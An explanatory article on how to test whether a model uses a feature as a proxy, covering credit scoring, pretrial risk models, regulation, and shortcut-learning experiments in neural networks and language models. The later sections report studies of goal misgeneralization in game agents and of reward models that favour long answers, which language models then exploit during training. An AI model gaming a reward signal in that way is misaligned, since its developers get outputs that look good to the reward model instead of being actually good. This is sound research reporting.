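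One result for sex was harder to dismiss, because the number of credit applications entered all three sex-neutral versions of the scorecard for people with blemished records without replacing anything similar. Its link with sex may have made it look less useful in the original data. Even so, men's and women's mean scores changed by less than half a point.

Redevelopment is the better match for the experimental test, because choosing features is part of learning. But its results are noisier, as the figures for age show. Each entry in the table is the change in mean score from the original model. The two restricted samples still contained people of different ages, so their models also included indicator variables for age.

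| | Everyone, with age indicators | Ages 32–61 only | Ages 40 and over only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, re-estimated | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.45 |
| Under 30, redeveloped | −1.39 | −0.36 | +0.15 |
| 62 and over, re-estimated | +1.28 | +1.21 | +1.39 |
| 62 and over, redeveloped | +1.87 | +1.66 | +1.67 |

The increase for older people is consistent across all six models, but the change for younger people ranges from a decrease of 1.39 points to a slight increase when the economists redeveloped the model. With one model per environment, it's impossible to say how much of that range is due to chance.

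### Why neutralising age made account age matter more

The Board's own 2007 figures for the model with age indicators were similar. Compared with the original model, the mean score rose by 1.5 points for people aged 62 and over and fell by 0.4 points for people under 30.

This is the opposite of what one might expect. Older people have older accounts and repay more reliably on average. If average account age were useful partly because it revealed a person's age, it would lose weight in an age-neutral model, and older people's scores would fall.

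Instead, account age counted for more in the age-neutral models. On the scorecard for people with clean records, the average account age of people under 30 most often fell in the range of 16 to 33 months, while for people aged 62 and over it was 110 to 152 months. The coefficients for these two ranges differed by 0.72 in log-odds in the original model and by about 0.97 in all three re-estimated age-neutral models. If two people had otherwise identical records, the one in the range with older accounts had about 2.1 times the other's odds of repaying in the original model and about 2.6 times in the age-neutral models.

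The formula for omitted variables gives a rough explanation. (It's exact only for least squares, and this was a logistic model.) The coefficient without T equals b + ck, so

0.72 ≈ 0.97 + ck, which gives ck ≈ −0.25.

Account age rises with a person's age, so k is positive and c must be negative. This means that among people with the same credit record, older people were slightly more likely to fall behind. The repayment data are consistent with this, because people aged 62 and over repaid slightly less well than their age-neutral scores predicted. Without data on age, the algorithm attributed some of this added risk to old accounts, so it understated how strongly they indicate reliability.

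Because account age revealed people's ages, the model gave it about a third less weight, which shifted the scores of both old and young people. A simple rule would miss this effect. Under that rule, a variable's capacity to reveal a protected attribute causes its use only if removing the capacity ends the use. Account age passes, which is right in one sense, since the model would have used it anyway.

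A rule that counts any change as proxy use has the opposite fault. It would put account age in the same category as P in case A, and the obvious remedy would be to drop account age. The Board points out that dropping it would be counterproductive because its weight is already too low. A signed measure avoids both mistakes because it gives account age a capacity-induced use of about −0.25.

Deleting the characteristic and retraining would also mislead an auditor. When the Board did this on the scorecard for clean records, the mean score of people under 30 rose by 5.4 points. Account age does lower young people's scores, but it would lower them more if it didn't also reveal their age. An auditor who saw the rise might wrongly conclude that account age harms young people by revealing their age. Deletion also made the predictions worse. On that scorecard, it moved 46% of people's scores by at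 least a point in the wrong direction and 30% in the right one.

The Board tried a more precise remedy, giving account age its age-neutral weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This removed nearly all of the effect for people under 30 but only about half of it for people aged 62 and over, so other characteristics must have contributed too.

Recent immigrants tend to have short US credit records, so the model scored them like young people, even though they repay like others of their own age. Their scores were therefore too low. Neutralising age lowered them by a further 0.7 points because it gave more weight to the short records. Making a model neutral with respect to one attribute can make it less accurate for another group.

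### When controlling for race and using one group disagree

In the credit data, the two ways of neutralising race gave nearly identical scores. But Yang and Dobbie found that they gave very different weights in data on pretrial release in New York City. They predicted who would miss a court date, using 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which judges had released a Black or white man before trial. The table shows how much each feature changes the predicted probability.

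| | Race left out | Race included | White defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | −0.028 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Charge of driving under the influence | −0.072 | −0.064 | −0.042 |
| Property charge | −0.015 | −0.013 | +0.026 |
| Each earlier failure to appear | +0.024 | +0.024 | +0.028 |

The coefficient on age shrinks by 7% if the auditor includes race and by 57% if the auditor trains on white defendants only. The coefficient on a property charge changes sign. An auditor who used the white-only results to measure capacity-induced use would conclude that most of the model's use of age came from what age reveals about race.

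That conclusion would be wrong. White defendants made up only 24% of the sample, and age predicted missed court dates much less well among them than among Black defendants. This difference explains most of the change in the white-only model. Since about three quarters of the sample was Black, averaging the figures from separate models for the two groups, weighted by group size, would probably give a result close to the figure with race included.

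Yang and Dobbie's aim was to find fair algorithms, not to test for proxies, and the white-only weights may still be attractive for that aim. Small differences in weights don't necessarily mean small differences in decisions. If judges released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, 63.6% of those released would be Black under a model that used race directly, and 69.5% under one that left race out. Removing the proxy effects as well would raise the Black share further.

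### The tests that regulators' definitions call for

Few regulators define a proxy in a way that requires either test. Some rules require only a measure of a feature's capacity to stand in for a protected attribute. Yang and Dobbie recount that in 2019 the US housing department proposed letting landlords screen tenants with an algorithm as long as its inputs were not "substitutes or close proxies" for protected attributes. An auditor could apply that standard without data on outcomes. Other rules limit the use of a feature whether or not it is a proxy. Harbour listed eight states, including California and Massachusetts, that restricted insurers' use of credit histories in 2007.

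Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms combines three conditions: the data or model must correlate with a protected attribute, it must lead to disproportionately negative outcomes for a protected group, and those outcomes must exceed what its link with losses and costs can reasonably justify. The last condition compares prices with losses but doesn't test why a feature predicts losses. Taken literally, it could allow the pure proxy in case A, because a model with P alone predicts a gap of 0.192 between the T groups' outcome rates, smaller than the true gap of 0.30. The draft testing rule on which Huang and Hooker based their method is closer to the observational test, since their method compares a feature's coefficient with and without race.

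New York's Department of Financial Services set out a different sequence in a 2024 letter to insurers. The insurer first checks whether its use of outside data or AI has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it looks for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need. The observational test is most relevant to the explanation, because an insurer could hardly justify a feature by its accuracy if the feature did not predict claims among people of the same race. The search for an alternative resembles the FTC's attempt to build a score with smaller racial differences.

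Federal lending policy has moved away from judging neutral practices by their effects. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases low priority. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining banks for unequal effects. The 2026 change to Regulation B then removed liability for those effects under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although the challenge filed in October could reverse the change.

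Deliberate use of a proxy remains illegal. Neither test can prove intent, but either can supply part of the evidence. If a feature predicts default only by revealing race, a lender can't say it chose the feature for any other predictive value.

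## Retraining experiments on neural networks and language models

Neither agency could retrain a commercial scoring model, but researchers who study neural networks routinely retrain their own. Many study shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but that developers don't want the network to rely on. They control how closely a shortcut tracks the intended feature, retrain the network and measure which of the two it uses.

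Here, T is the intended feature and P is the shortcut. The network should rely on T, whereas a lender's model should not rely on race. The network can also observe T, while a lender withholds race from its model, so any use of P is more surprising. In case A, least squares stops using P once it receives T. Neural networks often use P even when T is available, so P's usefulness is a poorer guide to whether they use it than it is for simple models.

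### Features that are easy to learn

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the outcome from how easily a network can extract it. They generated datasets with two classes and two hidden features, an intended feature and a shortcut. The sign of the intended feature matched the class in 90% of examples, and the sign of the shortcut did so in 90% or fewer. The network received only a list of 100 numbers that mixed the two features. The researchers made the shortcut easier to extract by increasing its contribution to those numbers, in some runs to 64 times that of the intended feature.

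The researchers trained each network on 3,200 examples and tested it on 900 combinations of the two features. They scored how closely its answers followed the shortcut rather than the intended feature, then subtracted the score of the most accurate possible classifier. A result of 0 means the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as that classifier does, and the maximum is 1.

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract. If it was easy enough to extract, they relied on it more even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models had almost none, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it. In images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, a standard image network likewise relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less well.

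Multiplying a proxy P by 10 doesn't change the predictions of ordinary least squares, because the coefficient shrinks to a tenth, but it could make a neural network use P more. This complicates the experimental test. Some methods remove P's capacity to stand in for the protected attribute by changing P's values, for example by repairing its distribution. These methods might change how much the model uses P simply by making P easier or harder to extract. Reweighting avoids this problem because it leaves P's values unchanged.

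### The agent that ran to the right

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin (T) and going right (P) earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

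An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59% of 50,000 levels, but it may often have done so by accident. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they had not ignored it completely.

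The researchers then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels greatly increased how often the agents went for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them everywhere. In a similar experiment with mazes, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. But when Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a larger region, the agents continued to use location until the region was quite large.

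The CoinRun agents also show how hard it can be to identify P. Each agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials. The component that estimated reward was using the wall as a stand-in for the coin, while the component that chose actions was using the rightward direction. An auditor who tested only one of these features could miss the other.

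### Reward models that favour long answers

To make a language model more helpful, developers often collect pairs of answers and record which answer in each pair people prefer. They train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model's answers usually get longer during this training.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated conversations (RLCD). They balanced the data by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each length difference. They measured the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same question.

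| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with reward, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of length with reward, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

In WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would be right only 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between answer length and reward was 0.72. A feature that is only slightly useful can therefore strongly influence a network's output.

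Balancing is a cruder change than capacity removal. Like shuffling P across everyone, it breaks the link between length (P) and preference (Y) whatever the reason for that link, even if people preferred longer answers simply because they were long. The results for WebGPT and Stack show that the reward models favoured long answers because length predicted preference. To test whether length was standing in for quality, the researchers would have needed to rate quality separately and then make length independent of that rating.

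On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation. This could be partly because the measure compares different answers instead of changing the length of one answer. A reward model that gives higher scores for detail will tend to score long answers highly even if length itself has no effect.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy examples dominate training. They tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each pair as it learned, and found that it barely favored either answer in most pairs. The longer answer was the preferred one in most of the pairs the model ranked confidently and correctly, while the shorter answer was preferred in most of those it ranked confidently but wrongly.

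Another change to the data worked better on RLCD. The researchers added pairs in which the winner answered the question and the loser answered a different question. This lowered the correlation to 0.43 without reducing accuracy, although the added pairs didn't target length. Giving the network something else to learn may have made it rely less on length.

Later researchers have combined balancing with other measures. For example, *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) adds an explicit length penalty.

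### A cue that triggers unnecessary searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the experimental test in *Spurious Tool Use*, because they varied the shortcut's capacity in steps. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. Web searches help with the factual questions but not with the maths.

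The researchers at first added a cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, to all of the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cue (P) therefore revealed the type of question (T), although the model could also identify the type from the question itself. They trained further models with a weaker link between the cue and the question type. To measure use of the cue, they gave each model the same maths problems with and without it and compared how often the model searched the web. The last column shows results for GSM8K, a set of maths problems from a different source than the training problems.

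| Share of cued training examples that called for a search | Searches with the cue | Searches without it | Difference | Difference on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | 13.4% | 1.3% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 13.5% | 1.8% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 0.1% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 3.3% | 1.2% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

When the cue revealed nothing about the type of question (the last row), the model almost stopped using it, so the cue's capacity to reveal the type caused most of its use. Use doesn't fall in proportion to capacity, but seems to drop sharply somewhere between 80% and 70%. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact position of the drop could be due to chance. The two sets of maths problems aren't independent evidence of that position, because the same six models answered both.

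The reward depended only on the final answer, so unnecessary searches did not lower it. In another run, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. The difference fell from 21.7 points to 0, although the cue still predicted the question type perfectly. Capacity-induced use therefore depends on what the training rewards as well as on the data.

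Instructions during training can also affect how much a model relies on a pattern in its data. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge the sentiment of reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance were more positive. This made the model less accurate on test reviews with the opposite pattern. Most of that loss disappeared when the researchers told the model during training to rely on the pattern and left out that instruction in the test.

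### How many counterexamples are enough

In the search experiment, the model still used the cue when 20% of the cued examples were counterexamples, whereas 2% made a large difference in CoinRun. The number of counterexamples needed also varies among language models.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced an error made by Tülu 3, a language model with public training data, to its fine-tuning examples. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model would reply that he didn't invent it. About 250 of the 940,000 examples asked about inventions credited to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and taught the model to object. The model had learned to object to the form of the question (P), not just to false claims (T).

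The researchers retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, and with added examples of correct answers to questions about true inventions. Removing the original examples or adding the new ones made the model reject fewer true facts, and every version still rejected over 90% of the false ones. The 250 original examples came from a set of about 11,000 that taught the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole set lowered the rate of mistaken objections further. A model's use of P can therefore come from several parts of its training data, including parts that don't contain P.

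Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that more data of the same kind doesn't stop a model from learning spurious correlations. They fine-tuned a language model to choose between invented hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant features such as the building's age correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data and 64% when they reversed the correlation. They then added ties to the training data. These were pairs of roughly equally good hotels that differed in the irrelevant features, with the winner chosen at random. Accuracy rose to 87% on the reversed data and didn't fall on data with the original correlation.

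The choice of counterexamples also affects the results. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the ties on which a model trained without ties had the strongest preference. With 500 of these, a one-billion-parameter model reached 92.1% on reversed hotel data, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random. In a second task, where the shortcut was the number of emojis in an answer, the model reached 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

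Partial capacity removal is therefore hard for an auditor to interpret, because if an alteration leaves P with some capacity, the remaining use could be anywhere from almost none to almost all of the original.

### Testing a smaller model instead

An auditor who can't afford to retrain a large model might run the experiment on a smaller one, since the direction of an effect is often the same in both. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues found that linear models, small neural networks and a language model all relied on the irrelevant features, and that ties reduced this reliance in each. The size of the effect differed, however. In the small networks, ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to 70%, a much larger gain than in the language model, though the tasks also differed.

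*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes a method for predicting how the choice of training examples affects a model. The researchers built it using only a model with half a billion parameters, then tested it on models with up to 7 billion by retraining them on 100 subsets of the data. The method gave the best predictions on every evaluation dataset. This evidence is indirect because two models could respond similarly to the same examples overall and still differ in how they use one feature.

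A small model can also fail to learn a shortcut. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks relied on the shortcut more. In the search experiment, the model picked up a cue only for a tool it had learned to use well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, and cues attached to those questions triggered searches, but its accuracy on maths hardly improved, and cues attached to maths problems triggered little unnecessary use of Python. A model too small to learn the task might therefore not use the cue even if the full model uses it heavily. Running the experiment at several model sizes would show whether larger models use the cue more.

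### Fine-tuning only

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text (pretraining), and developers then fine-tune them on much smaller datasets. The language-model experiments above repeated only the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than repeating both stages. This shows what the altered data contributed, but it does not remove whatever the model learned in pretraining.

The search experiment suggests that pretraining affects which cues a model picks up. When Yang and colleagues attached a cue that looked like a web index reference to the factual questions, searches on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points. Cues that looked like computer code, attached just as consistently to the same questions, raised searches by at most 3.5 points. Neither kind of cue had much effect before the reinforcement learning. The model probably picked up the first kind more readily because pretraining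 had already linked such text with searching.

Fine-tuning only part of a model can hide a shortcut. *Belief-Sim* (2026) measured how often removing a shortcut from the input changed the predicted label. In one test of a Qwen model, the label changed for 11% of examples after fine-tuning the whole model and for none after fine-tuning only its final part.

Later training stages can also change the result. Murray and colleagues didn't repeat the reinforcement learning that followed Tülu 3's fine-tuning. They report preliminary evidence that this stage can weaken or strengthen a learned shortcut, though the shortcut's direction seems to stay the same. In one case where the shortcut clearly survived, adding typesetting code to maths questions made the finished model use a Python library 50% more often, although it had no way to run Python.

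### Estimating the effect of each training example

The cheapest substitute avoids retraining altogether. Influence functions estimate how a small change in the weight of one training example would change the trained model. If U is the model's use of P, the estimated effect of adding one more copy of example i is

Aᵢ = −∇U · H⁻¹gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on that example, which gives the direction in which the example pushes the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the total loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so H⁻¹gᵢ gives how far they would move. ∇U converts that movement into a change in use. If the auditor gives each example the weight wᵢ, the predicted change in use is the sum of (wᵢ − 1)Aᵢ.

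Among 1,000 people in case A, P and T differ for 100. An extra copy of one of these people lowers the use of P by 0.00054 on average, and an extra copy of one of the other 900 raises it by 0.00006 on average. Reweighting adds four copies of each person in the first group and removes 0.44 of a copy of each person in the second. The predicted change is −0.216 − 0.024 = −0.24, exactly what retraining would give. In case B, the average effects are all 0, so the predicted change is 0, which is also correct.

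The prediction is exact because the model uses least squares and the reweighting doesn't change the overall distribution of P. For other models it's an approximation that works best for small changes. *Selective Tie Learning* tested this approximation on simple models by adding one tie at a time and refitting. The estimated changes in reliance on the irrelevant features had an overall error of 4.2%, and 99.8% had the right sign. But according to the paper, such estimates ignore interactions between examples, which matter more as the examples' total weight grows.

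For neural networks, the usual check is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its training data and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. *Bergson* (2026), a software library, compares four estimation methods with 400 retrainings of GPT-2, a small language model. Random differences between training runs add noise to the score, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise.

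The agreement can be poor. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), linear estimates had a correlation of 0.34 in one set of experiments and 0.03 in another. Part of the problem is adding up the effects of separate examples. On a task with twelve groups of training data, one nonlinear method had a correlation of 0.16 when it predicted the effect of a whole subset directly, but 0.03 when the researchers reduced its predictions to a score for each group and added up the scores.

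Even a high score would not be enough for an auditor to rely on these estimates. In case A, P still equals T for about 90% of people in a random half of the data, so the check barely changes P's capacity. Capacity removal systematically shifts weight towards the people for whom P and T differ, and estimates that work for random subsets may fail under that shift. These checks also usually measure errors on test examples, not the model's use of a particular feature.

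Estimates are therefore more useful for choosing experiments than for replacing them. Murray and colleagues first used a search tool to look for features of the training prompts that often accompany an unwanted behaviour. Their tool compares descriptions of the text instead of calculating influence. The researchers then retrained the model to check whether the suspected examples had caused its false objections.
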